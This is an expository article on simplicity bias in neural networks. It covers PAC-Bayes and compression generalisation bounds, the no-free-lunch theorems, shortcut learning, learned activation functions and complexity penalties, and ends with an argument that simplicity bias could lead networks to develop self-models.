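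If the labels are revealed one at a time, P(U) is the product of the probabilities that the prior assigns to each correct label, given the labels before it. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 86 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. The bound on the error is roughly one minus this mean, or 14 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

A better prior cannot help with random labels. Every prior divides a total probability of one among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, so a randomly chosen combination is very unlikely to receive much more than the average share. The bound can be informative only when the labels have a pattern that the prior favours.

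### The 2018 bounds and measured error

Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated the bound for MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 photographs. They merged the ten categories of each dataset into two groups of five and trained both networks on 10,000 images to zero training error.

| Images | Convolutional: measured error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: measured error | Fully connected: bound |
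|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds rank the three collections in the right order of difficulty, but they are loose. On MNIST, the convolutional network's bound is nearly six times its measured error, and on CIFAR-10 the fully connected network's bound is above the 50 per cent error expected from guessing. Working backwards from the convolutional network's bounds with δ = 0.05 gives ln(1/P(U)) of about 1,430 on MNIST and 6,620 on CIFAR-10. The true CIFAR-10 labels are therefore about 10¹³⁴ times as probable as an average labelling, but this advantage hardly lowers the bound because it is spread over 10,000 labels.

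As the researchers replaced more of the labels with random ones, P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude, and the bound rose along with the measured error.

These figures are estimates, not strict guarantees. They assume that training samples from the random-weight posterior, and they use the Gaussian-process calculation, which appeared to overestimate probabilities and so may make the bounds look tighter than they are. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the figures' agreement with measured trends supports the approximations taken together.

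Bounds based on the trained weights do not follow these trends as well. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) tested many such measures on ResNet-50, a standard image network. One, the path norm, adds up the strengths of all the paths from input to output. On small training sets, reducing the Adam optimiser's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it about a millionfold but barely changed the test error. A PAC-Bayes measure with a prior over weights was steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The 2018 kind of bound, which uses a prior over functions, distinguished the three datasets and also followed the fall in error as training sets grew.

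Louis co-developed the bound that did best in this comparison. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that its stability comes with drawbacks. The bound does not take the optimiser into account, so it cannot reflect improvements that the optimiser brings, and the Gaussian process behind it leaves out feature learning.

### Compression bounds

Instead of measuring how often random weights produce a function, one can choose a prior that favours functions with short descriptions. If a trained network compresses to a file of *C* bits, this prior gives it a probability of about 2^(−*C*). Wilson explains how to turn the file size into a bound, which in simplified form is

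error ≤ training error + √[(*C* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*m*]

To use the formula, one trains a network with any optimiser, compresses it, and enters the compressed file size and the training error. The formula applies to every network that the prior covers, so it needs no assumption about how training leads to a particular one.

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compress a network in three steps. They start from random weights and adjust only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random matrix converts into changes to all the weights. They then round these numbers to a few shared values. Finally, they encode the most common values with the fewest bits. The starting weights and the matrix do not depend on the data, so they do not count towards the file size.

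Lotfi and colleagues' best MNIST network compresses to 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits. With 60,000 training images, the simplified formula adds about 13 percentage points to the training error. Their tighter formula gives a total error bound of 11.6 per cent. Their bounds hold with 95 per cent confidence, and the table compares them with the best earlier ones. The tasks keep all the categories separate this time, so guessing is wrong more often.

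| Images | Error from guessing | Best earlier bound | Bound of Lotfi and colleagues | Their bound with a prior learned from part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 46.5% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 89.9% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

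The figures in the last column look far better, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that they explain less. To get these figures, they train a network on part of the data and centre the prior on the result. The bound then covers only what the network learns from the rest, which is almost nothing. The calculation therefore amounts to testing a finished network on held-out images, which reliably certifies that the error is low but doesn't explain why.

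For ImageNet, even the improved bound is loose. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), which obtained the first informative bounds on problems of this size, called them "far from tight". It estimated that a network with 90 per cent training accuracy and 70 per cent test accuracy would have a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 kibibytes. For such a network, the simplified formula gives an error bound of about 36 per cent, close to the test error of 30 per cent.

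Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network to 46.3 kilobytes, close to that size, but their bound was still about 94 per cent. The file size accounts for only about 32 percentage points of this, so most of the bound must come from the compressed network's mistakes on its training images.

Zhang and Louis make a similar criticism of the method in general. They found that the compressed network's training error is large and grows with the training set until it is close to the test error. The complexity term hardly changes with the amount of data on either CIFAR-10 or MNIST. They conclude that the bounds mostly measure how much accuracy the compression destroys, while the original networks often have almost no training error.

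The guarantee for the compressed network is still valid, and it shows that a very short description can capture much of what a network learns about MNIST. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the original network. Their method also gives tighter bounds for smaller models, although larger ones tend to generalise better in practice.

At the end of 2025, Zhang and Louis still described these as the tightest bounds available. Researchers are still working on alternatives. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), for example, bases its bounds on the quality of a network's internal representations.

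### Data that do not suit the prior

Lotfi and colleagues also shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels to remove the structure in the data, and every bound rose to 100 per cent. Networks restricted to a few adjustable numbers could no longer fit the labels, and networks with enough adjustable numbers to fit them took up more space than the training data. As in the random-label experiment, the architecture and training method were unchanged, so the difference came from the data.

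On normal images, a convolutional network compresses better than a fully connected one with the same number of weights (500,000), and has a better generalisation bound. When the researchers shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network became much harder to compress and its bound became worse than the fully connected network's. The fully connected network did not get worse, because it does not use information about which pixels are neighbours.

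If every image is rearranged in the same way, the labels are as predictable in principle as before, since anyone who knows the rearrangement can reverse it. Only the encoding has changed, so a function that is simple for a convolutional network in one encoding can be complex in another.

### Simple classes and simple functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations based on simplicity bias have changed what "simple" describes. In classical theory it describes a class of functions, and a theorem links the low capacity of a class to a small gap between training error and true error. The newer accounts use it for individual functions that are smooth, have small weights or have short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that links these properties to good predictions. They think the familiar word, with its association with Occam's razor, makes a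 substantial assumption look like an established principle.

There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, so they compute fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ functions. If one of these functions fits 10,000 examples, classical theory limits its error to about 7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The calculation uses the number of functions but not their simplicity. Any other list of 2¹⁰⁰¹ functions, drawn up before seeing the data, gives the same limit, even if every function on it is complex. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote a 1978 remark by Judea Pearl that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental".

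A short formula does not guarantee low capacity either. The curves sin(α*x*) have a single adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite.

The PAC-Bayes bounds are the most obvious counterexample to the claim that no theorem exists, because they depend on the prior probability of individual functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are probable under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the task. The derivation above supports them. A prior that favoured complex functions would yield an equally valid bound, which would be tight for any task whose labels were fitted by the complex functions it favoured. The theorem therefore connects accuracy with prior probability. It connects accuracy with simplicity only if random networks favour simple functions, as the sampling experiments found, and real tasks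 have labels that this prior makes probable.

Classical theory also depends on choosing a suitable class of functions, since a class that contains no good function will predict badly. When the class has low capacity, a bad choice shows up as high training error. But a network that can fit anything can reach low training error even if its bias towards simple functions doesn't suit the task.

PAC-Bayes bounds partly restore the warning, because researchers can estimate P(U) or the compressed size from the training data alone. The bound is useless for shuffled labels, but for the true MNIST labels it is far below the error rate of guessing. Researchers can therefore test whether a particular dataset suits the prior, and some datasets do. The objection is stronger against the general claim that preferring simple functions is a good policy whatever the task.

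### Dependence on language

Sterkenburg and colleagues also argue that no function is simple in itself, because a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. In the three-bit example from the beginning, the training data left open what happens when the first two bits are both 1, and copying the last bit was the simplest rule in the language used there.

Suppose someone describes each input by its first two bits and a third quantity, *z*. Let *z* equal the last bit, except when the first two bits are both 1, in which case *z* is the opposite of the last bit. The two rules then exchange descriptions:

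| Rule | Described with the last bit | Described with *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 0 for 110 and 1 for 111 | Copy the last bit | Copy *z*, but reverse it if the first two bits are both 1 |
| Outputs 1 for 110 and 0 for 111 | Copy the last bit, but reverse it if the first two bits are both 1 | Copy *z* |

The two languages are mirror images, so neither is simpler than the other by its own standards. We cannot use the training data to choose between them, because *z* and the last bit are equal in all six examples. Lempel-Ziv complexity does not settle the matter either, because the two rules swap output strings if we list the inputs in numerical order of the first two bits and *z*.

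Kolmogorov complexity offers a partial answer, since changing the programming language changes it by at most a constant. If a 1,000-bit program can translate between two languages, ln(1/P(U)) differs by at most 693 under the corresponding priors. The effect on the bound shrinks with more data, from up to 7 percentage points with 10,000 examples to less than a tenth of a point with a million.

This answer is limited because the constant can be arbitrarily large for languages that differ enough, and because the answer applies only to languages that can express every program, whereas a network's prior comes from a particular architecture. In the shuffled-pixel experiment, no such constant limited how much a change of encoding hurt the convolutional network. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias. A full explanation would have to show why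 functions that are simple for ReLU networks, in the usual encodings, tend to be the right ones.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s prove that no preference among functions is right for every task. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer showed that every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples when all possible yes-or-no tasks are weighted equally.

In the three-bit example, the simplest rule predicts 0 for 110 and 1 for 111. Suppose each of the four rules that fit the data is equally likely to be correct. Both predictions are right under one of these rules, only one is right under two of them, and neither is right under the fourth, so on average one of the two predictions is right. Every other pair of predictions has the same average, so a learner that always chose the most complicated rule would do equally well.

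Mingard and colleagues accept that their strongly biased network, their weakly biased network and a learner with no bias would perform equally badly in their experiments on seven-bit functions if the results were averaged over all targets.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, object to the way the theorem averages over tasks. Almost all functions have no pattern, so they dominate an equal average over all functions. To illustrate this, the paper proves a version of the theorem for random labels. With high probability, no classifier whose description is short compared with the number of examples can do noticeably better than guessing, even on the labels it has seen. Learning fails in that setting because the labels have no pattern, so the result has little bearing on tasks whose labels do have one.

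Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling neural networks' bias a preference for simplicity does not explain why it suits real tasks. They do not base this objection on these theorems, since classical methods also need a bias that suits the task.

### Evidence that real data are structured

The strongest reply to this complaint is that researchers can measure the match between networks and data. Goldblum and colleagues start by testing whether real labels could be random. A classifier that assigns probabilities to labels can also compress them, because a label with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. For example, a binary label that the classifier predicts with 90 per cent confidence takes 0.15 bits instead of 1. The total compressed size also includes the compressed classifier and the code needed to run it.

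They used fully connected networks to compress the labels of several tabular datasets, and convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In most cases the total compressed length was well below that of the uncompressed labels. Random labels almost never compress by that much, so they could reject the hypothesis that real-world labels are uniformly random.

They then gave convolutional networks a kind of data the networks weren't designed for. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, and turned each column into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relation to each other, but the networks still generalised, and compression bounds accounted for most of their measured performance.

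Language models showed a related preference for simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues defined a small language for generating number sequences to measure the complexity of each sequence directly. GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to simpler sequences, and this preference was stronger in its larger versions. Models with random weights also favoured simpler sequences.

Wilson concludes from these results that designers can allow every function while making some more likely than others, instead of excluding some in advance. He calls this a soft inductive bias. In one test, an order-15 polynomial with larger penalties on its higher-order terms matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised order-15 polynomial, whatever the amount of data or the complexity of the target. He also cites a finding that trained vision transformers can respond more consistently to shifted images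 than convolutional networks, although only convolutional networks have this property built in. He thinks a general bias towards compression can lead a network to learn structure that engineers would otherwise have to build in.

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a proof that simple functions predict well on every task, so any explanation of why they work in practice must include a fact about the tasks people actually face. Goldblum and colleagues provide evidence for such a fact in several unrelated fields.

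Their evidence leaves two gaps. First, a short description does not make a function probable under a network's prior. Parity, for example, has a very short program, but random ReLU networks almost never compute it. Compressible labels are therefore necessary for good predictions but not sufficient. Second, the researchers used neural networks for the compression, so their results show that networks suit these datasets, but not why.

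The strength of the simplicity bias needs explaining as well as its direction. The number of functions grows with complexity, and in standard networks the bias roughly cancels this growth. Mingard and colleagues note that a slightly weaker bias would probably lead to overfitting, and that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find. Empirically, standard networks lie near the balance point between these problems, and the compressibility of data does not explain why.

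### Why the match might exist

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to fill the gap and endorse none of them. The boldest is that the world itself is simple. The philosopher E. K. Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He accepts that nothing deeper can justify this principle, but argues that induction has to start somewhere. Mingard and colleagues similarly suggest that the success of networks in so many sciences reflects something deep about the structure of nature.

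If the laws of nature are simple, it is less surprising that a bias towards simplicity works in so many fields. But Sterkenburg and colleagues find the assumption hard to believe at that level of generality. They also point out that inferring a simple world from the success of machine learning gets the explanation backwards, because the success is what needs explaining. Simplicity also depends on the language of description. Physical laws may be short in mathematical notation, but that does not mean the rule linking pixel values to the word "dog" is simple for a ReLU network.

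A more modest proposal is that people make datasets simple when they decide what to record, sort it into categories and put it into a standard format. The images in CIFAR-10, for instance, are all the same small size, and each has exactly one of ten labels. The proposal only requires that collecting and sorting tend to leave patterns a network can find, not that anyone plants a particular pattern.

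This explanation requires no claim about the universe, and it fits what philosophers of science have observed about the work of making data usable. It is less convincing for text from the internet, which people wrote for other purposes and developers collect with little sorting. It also does not explain its central step, which is how ordinary curation would produce the kind of simplicity that neural networks favour.

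The last option is to explain the match separately for each field, without a general principle. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss an example from image recognition. The philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that natural images follow very specific statistical patterns, including correlations among many pixels at once and power laws, in which a quantity changes by a fixed factor each time the scale doubles. On their account, deep networks succeed because they are good at finding such patterns. This explanation is more specific than saying that the world is simple, and researchers can check it against real images.

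This explanation is limited because it covers success on images, but not why convolutional networks also generalised on airline delays. It is also unclear whether the patterns in question amount to simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this option a retreat, because it replaces a general rule with separate studies of which bias suits which field, and on some tasks a weaker preference for simple functions works better. Batterman and Woodward leave open whether the same power laws occur in other kinds of data. If they do, the explanation could also account for much of the success on those data.

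## When the simplest fitting function is wrong

A simple function can fit every training example and still be wrong. Training images may contain an easy clue that later images lack, or the correct rule may be more complex than the functions a network learns easily. Both problems depend partly on the order in which a network learns the patterns in its data.

### Simple patterns first

So far, simplicity bias has meant that random weights, or completed training runs, give simple functions more often than complex ones. Researchers also use the term for a network's tendency to fit simple patterns before complex ones during a single training run.

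In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), Rahaman and colleagues described this order in terms of frequency. If the target is the sum of a wave that varies slowly with the input and one that varies rapidly, a network trained by gradient descent matches the slow wave first. Refinetti and colleagues (2023) similarly found that their networks first classified inputs by averages and pairwise correlations, and used more complex statistics only later.

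In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) distinguish this spectral bias from the related simplicity bias of random weights. They trained several kinds of network on a table of electricity data, including some whose architecture favoured complex functions. Complexity rose steadily during training in all of them, but rose furthest in the network that predicted best.

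Complexity does not always rise during training. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on CIFAR-10. CLIP had already learned to match images with captions. During fine-tuning, its sensitivity to finer detail in the images first fell and then rose. They suggest that the network was first adjusting to the new images and then starting to overfit them.

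The clearest exception is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and begins to predict new ones only much later. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps around at 97, as a clock does at 12). By their measure, explained below, complexity rose while the network memorised and peaked near the point where its error on new cases dropped. It then fell, so the network generalised with a simpler function than the one it had used to memorise.

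### Shortcut learning

If a simple pattern already fits every training example, further training may add little, which is a problem when the pattern is unreliable. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that sorts photographs of birds into water birds and land birds. Most water birds in the training set appear in front of water, so the network can score well by using the background and then fail on a duck in a field. Relying on such a clue is called shortcut learning.

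Shah and colleagues isolated the effect with an artificial dataset in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). Each image pairs a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, with a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or a truck. In the training data, each digit always appears with the same kind of vehicle, so either half of the image is enough to predict the label. To find out which half a network uses, the researchers randomised one half of each test image and checked whether accuracy fell.

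Zhang and colleagues rebuilt this dataset in 2026 and trained a small vision transformer on it. The network classified 99.85 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and the same share when the vehicles were random. When the digits were random, accuracy fell to 48.05 per cent, about chance, so the network had learned to classify images by their digits and had learned almost nothing about the vehicles.

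This network generalises extremely well by the standards of the previous sections. A PAC-Bayes bound would not reveal the problem, because it assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. Nothing in the training data marks the digit as the wrong feature, and an engineer who wanted to recognise digits would be satisfied with the network. The error comes from a mismatch between the training data and the network's later use, which a preference for simple functions cannot take into account.

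### The cost of a feature in bits

Shortcuts do not always win, and Marty and colleagues propose a rule for when a network will give one up. They treat learning as compression. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of *N* training examples to someone who already has the inputs. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a predictive model and then uses it to encode the labels:

total bits = L(*p*) + Σ −log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*)

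Here L(*p*) is the model's description length, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives the correct label *y* for the input *x*. The first part is fixed for each model, while the second grows in proportion to *N*. The best model has the smallest total, so which model is best can change as the data accumulate.

In an example with invented numbers, a model that uses a simple feature takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per label, which corresponds to a yes-or-no prediction that is right about 89 per cent of the time. A model that uses a complex feature takes 1,000 bits to describe but only 0.1 bits per label, because it is right nearly 99 per cent of the time.

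| Training cases | Simple feature, total bits | Complex feature, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 1,050 |
| 2,250 | 1,225 | 1,225 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 2,000 |

The complex feature takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per case, so it gives a shorter total description after 900/0.4 = 2,250 cases. If the simple feature were less reliable and needed 0.7 bits per label, the break-even point would be 1,500 cases. If the complex feature took 2,000 bits to describe, it would be 4,750.

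A Bayesian learner with the kind of prior used for compression bounds makes the same trade-off. It starts with odds of 2⁹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the simple feature, and each case multiplies the odds by 2^(−0.4) on average. A learner with a strong bias towards simplicity can therefore still learn a complex rule if the simple one makes enough mistakes. In Shah's dataset the digit predicts every label correctly, so on this account no amount of training data would make the network use the vehicles instead.

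### Predicted and observed switches

To test the rule, Marty and colleagues estimated L(*p*) from learning curves. They shuffled every feature except one, trained a network on more and more of this data, and used each version of the network to encode the next batch of labels. Early versions predict badly, so they need more bits than the final version would. The sum of these extra bits is the model's estimated description length. If the first 1,000 labels took an average of 0.3 extra bits each and later labels took none, the estimate would be 300 bits.

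The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. Each digit was red or green, and some images had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right-hand edge. The images came from two artificial sources, which used opposite colour codes.

In the first scenario, three quarters of the images came from one source. Colour alone therefore predicted the label 75 per cent of the time, while shape predicted it perfectly. The theory implies that a network should use colour when it has few examples and shape when it has many.

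In the second scenario, the two sources were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15 per cent of the labels, so shape could predict the label with at most 85 per cent accuracy. The watermark identified the source, and together with the colour it determined the label exactly, but to use it the network had to memorise 50 patterns for each source. The theory implies that the network here will switch from shape to watermarks as the data increase.

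For each feature, the researchers shuffled its values across the test images and recorded how much accuracy dropped. They defined the observed switching point as the training set size at which the drop for one feature overtook the drop for the other. Across all the variations they tried, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually and used both features for a while, whereas the theory only compares models that use one or the other.

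This is good but limited evidence for the trade-off. The experiments used one small, fully connected network, because the estimate requires retraining it for every sample size. L(*p*) also depends on that network, since a feature counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples. The theory therefore predicts which feature a network will use from how quickly it learns each one alone, but doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape.

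In the second scenario, following the usual advice to collect more data makes the network less dependable. The network relied on shape, the reliable feature, when it had few examples, but switched to the watermarks when it had many, and watermarks are useless for images from a new source. More data removes a shortcut that is simpler than the correct rule, but it can also lead a network to an unreliable clue that is more complex than the correct rule and fits the training data better. Simplicity bias can protect the network from that kind of clue when the training set is small.

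### Activation functions fitted to the task

Simplicity can also be a handicap when the test data come from the same source as the training data. Teney and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by letting each task determine the network's bias. They had already found that the activation function strongly influences how complex a function an untrained network favours, so they made its shape adjustable. They typically defined it by its height at about 50 points between −5 and +5, joined by straight lines, which allows smooth, wavy or jagged shapes.

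The search has two nested loops. The inner loop trains a network from new random weights with the current activation function. The outer loop then adjusts the activation function to lower the error on examples held out from that training, and the process repeats with new weights and a new split of the data. Finally, the researchers freeze the function and use it to train networks in the ordinary way. The search therefore selects the function for generalisation, and the researchers measure its effect on complexity only afterwards.

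In image classification, the learned activation functions performed about as well as ReLU on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and only slightly better on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant very close to the already widely used GELU. When it started from a flat line, it found wave-like functions that performed equally well.

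The results changed when the same images became a regression task, in which the network outputs one number and the nearest category number counts as its answer. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* gives these accuracies for networks with four hidden layers:

| Images | ReLU | Activation function learned for that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9% | 75.1% |
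| SVHN | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 22.6% |

In a smaller network on Fashion-MNIST, ReLU scored 53.1 per cent, the average learned activation function 56.6 and the best 57.2, so a lucky search does not explain the gains. But the learned functions were specialised, and the one learned on SVHN lowered accuracy on MNIST from 76.7 to 61.0 per cent.

The more accurate networks also computed more complex functions on regression, but there was no such relation on classification. We would expect this if a regression network's single output has to jump between distant values for similar images, such as a 4 and a 9. But few people would number the categories of CIFAR-10 and train a network to predict the number, so this result is better evidence about the mechanism than about practice.

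Tables of data are a more realistic case. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the correct answer. Teney and colleagues used 16 real datasets on which ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, a method that divides the data with a series of sharp thresholds. Learned activation functions closed the gap. Networks did best when each column first passed through its own learned function, and these networks sometimes beat the trees. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU networks did quite well on some of them. Goldblum and colleagues' finding that convolutional networks generalise on tables still stands, because a network can generalise without being the best available method.

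Learned activation functions also removed the delay in grokking. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation function reached high test accuracy about ten times faster than ReLU networks. The falling complexity in the modulo-97 experiment suggests that the generalising solution is simpler than a memorised one, but it may still be more complex than the functions ReLU networks learn easily.

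It is less certain that the learned activation functions help by correcting a bias towards excessive simplicity. For modular addition, the search found an activation function resembling a sine wave, with a frequency that depended on the modulus. A repeating function suits a repeating task, and the solution might even count as simple if sine waves were among the basic terms used to describe it. On SVHN, ReLU networks and networks with learned activation functions differed in accuracy at the same measured complexity. These results show that ReLU's bias is wrong for some tasks, but excessive simplicity is probably only part of the reason. The experiments used only small, fully connected networks.

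### A penalty on bending

The opposite intervention is to push a network further towards simplicity. For this Zhang and colleagues developed a measure of complexity that training can reduce directly. They pick two training examples and blend one into the other in small steps, recording the network's output at each step. They then fit the outputs with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard set of curves in which the curve of degree *k* swings up and down more often as *k* rises. If *c_k* is the coefficient of the curve of degree *k*, the effective degree is

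ED = Σ *k* |*c_k*|

averaged over many pairs of examples. Suppose the output along one path has coefficients of 0.5 for degree 1 and 0.05 for degree 2. Its effective degree is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A path with 0.2 for degree 1 and 0.3 for degree 5 bends much more, and has an effective degree of 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7.

Looking only along straight paths could hide some of a function's complexity, but the paper proves that this almost never happens for polynomials. With enough random paths, the polynomial of higher degree also has the higher average degree along the paths. For neural networks, the justification is empirical. Among ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 different settings, effective degree had a stronger linear relation to the gap between training and test accuracy than did the size of the weights or two versions of sharpness, which measures how fast the loss rises when the weights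 change. The researchers reported the best-performing variant of each measure.

A correlation does not show that lowering the effective degree would improve a network. To test this, the researchers added the effective degree to the training loss as a penalty. The table gives accuracy on new data.

| Task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 87.80% | 90.82% |
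| ImageNet, larger vision transformer | 71.37% | 72.76% |
| The same, with a stronger training recipe | 74.42% | 75.01% |
| ImageNet, CLIP with further training | 81.35% | 82.19% |
| Five test sets unlike ImageNet, same CLIP model | 53.69% | 55.29% |
| Whether one sentence implies another, BERT language model | 70.28% | 71.12% |

The penalty also helped game-playing agents on unseen levels in all four games tested. The gain on text was smaller than the variation between runs. The extra calculations roughly doubled training time in the CLIP experiment.

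These gains are consistent with the finding that ReLU is nearly optimal for image classification. That finding is about which activation function suits a small, fully connected network, so a penalty could still improve a transformer. The penalty had no effect on the images that join digits to vehicles. With random digits, accuracy was 47.95 per cent, as poor as before, which is unsurprising because the digit was already the simpler feature.

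### Which tasks reward more simplicity

Chang and colleagues varied the simplicity bias of CLIP's convolutional image networks in both directions. To strengthen it, they replaced the ReLU units with smoother ones, which made the networks less sensitive to fine detail relative to coarse shapes, and then trained the networks further on CIFAR-10. At the best setting for one network, ResNet-50, average accuracy on the original test set and two newer ones rose from 90.74 to 92.05 per cent. But accuracy under a common adversarial attack, which alters each image slightly to cause a mistake, fell from 41.21 to 26.59 per cent.

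The best strength also depended on the images and the architecture. On wildlife camera photographs, which contain more detail than the tiny CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional networks did best with mild smoothing. A vision transformer, which was already less sensitive to fine detail, did best when the researchers made it slightly more complex. Most improvements were a point or two, using the best of several settings.

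On present evidence, a push towards simplicity helps with ordinary image classification, including on moderately unfamiliar images, and it helped in the few games tested. A push towards complexity helps with regression, modular arithmetic and many tabular datasets. Nobody has reported whether the effective-degree penalty harms performance on those tasks, because its tests did not include them.

When new data resemble the training data, engineers can try several strengths of simplicity bias and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. This method fails when the training data contain a shortcut, because held-out examples from the same source contain it too. Teney and colleagues got a network to rely less on digits and more on photographs by learning a suitable activation function, but they needed validation images in which the digit no longer predicted the label. If training went on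 long enough, the network still returned to relying mainly on the digits.

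## The argument from simplicity to self-models

Some researchers argue in four steps that networks should develop self-models without a self-modelling objective:

1. Among the solutions that fit the training data, training tends to find simple ones.
2. Some tasks depend on facts about the system itself, such as what it can do or what it will do next.
3. One shared representation of those facts has a shorter description than a separate rule for every situation in which they matter.
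4. Training will therefore tend to produce such a representation, which is a self-model.

### Three versions of the argument

Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) gives an early version of the argument. It describes an agent that stores all its observations and actions and tries to compress the record. An efficient compressor creates a short internal code for anything that recurs, such as daylight. The agent is involved in every action and observation, so a code for the agent would also help compress the record. The first step is built into this design, because the agent is rewarded for every bit its compressor saves. Ordinary training has no such reward, so for most networks the first step depends on the simplicity biases of random weights and of training.

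In *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*, Hammond (2026) argues that learners that share a bias for simplicity should arrive at similar representations, because there are only a few ways to compress data well. He therefore expects networks to converge on brain-like solutions. He adds that predicting human text gives large language models representations of "self" and "other", which later training can turn into a consistent character.

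However, Hammond thinks simplicity leads to a self-model only with reinforcement learning after pre-training, which rewards a model for its results instead of for matching text. Some of the training he has in mind also rewards a model for criticising its own answers. Rewarding self-criticism is close to a self-modelling objective, so a self-model that resulted from it would not be a by-product of simplicity.

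The most formal version of the argument comes from Dev (2025), in *Source-Modeling as Compression*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It uses the same two-part code as Marty and colleagues, which adds the length of a model to the length of the data encoded with it. Given enough data, the shortest model that reproduces the source of the data gives the shortest total. Human text comes from human thought and experience, so Dev concludes that the shortest model of the text is a model of that thought and experience, and that its abilities include self-modelling. Dev also argues that standard training finds such short models, and assumes that networks with 10¹¹ to 10¹² weights are large enough to hold one.

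The claim about training is the weakest part of the proof. Dev treats gradient descent as sampling from a Bayesian posterior, which experiments support only under limited conditions. Dev also measures a network's description length by −log P(*w*), where P(*w*) is the prior probability of its weights. If the prior is a bell curve, this length grows with the sum of the squared weights. It therefore measures the size of the weights, which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found to be a poor guide to test error. It does not directly measure whether the network reuses its components.

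Even if the proof were sound, it would show only that the network models the people who wrote the text. A network can represent how people remember, doubt and plan without representing its own activations or dispositions.

None of the four steps is about consciousness, and Dev makes no claim about it. Schmidhuber calls an agent conscious whenever it actively uses its representation of itself, and Hammond relies on a theory that identifies awareness with the brain's model of its own attention. Someone could accept that networks form self-models and still reject both of these further claims.

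### When a shared representation is shorter

The third step is true only if the system needs the facts often enough. Suppose a self-model takes *c* bits to describe and each use of it takes another *u* bits, while a separate rule for one situation takes *r* bits. For *n* situations, the self-model gives the shorter description if

*c* + *un* < *rn*, or *n* > *c* / (*r* − *u*)

In an invented example, a self-model takes 600 bits plus 10 for each situation it is applied to, while separate rules take 30 bits per situation. The two are the same length at 30 situations. For ten situations, the separate rules are shorter, at 300 bits compared with 700. For a hundred, the self-model is shorter, at 1,600 bits compared with 3,000.

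Schmidhuber's observation that the agent is involved in everything does not by itself show that simplicity favours a self-model. If a robot's arm never changes length, a network can build that length into each movement, and repeating one fixed number adds little to the description. A self-model saves more when the facts about the agent are elaborate or variable. For instance, as a battery runs down, every separate rule about what the robot can still do would have to account for the change.

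### Functions and internal programs

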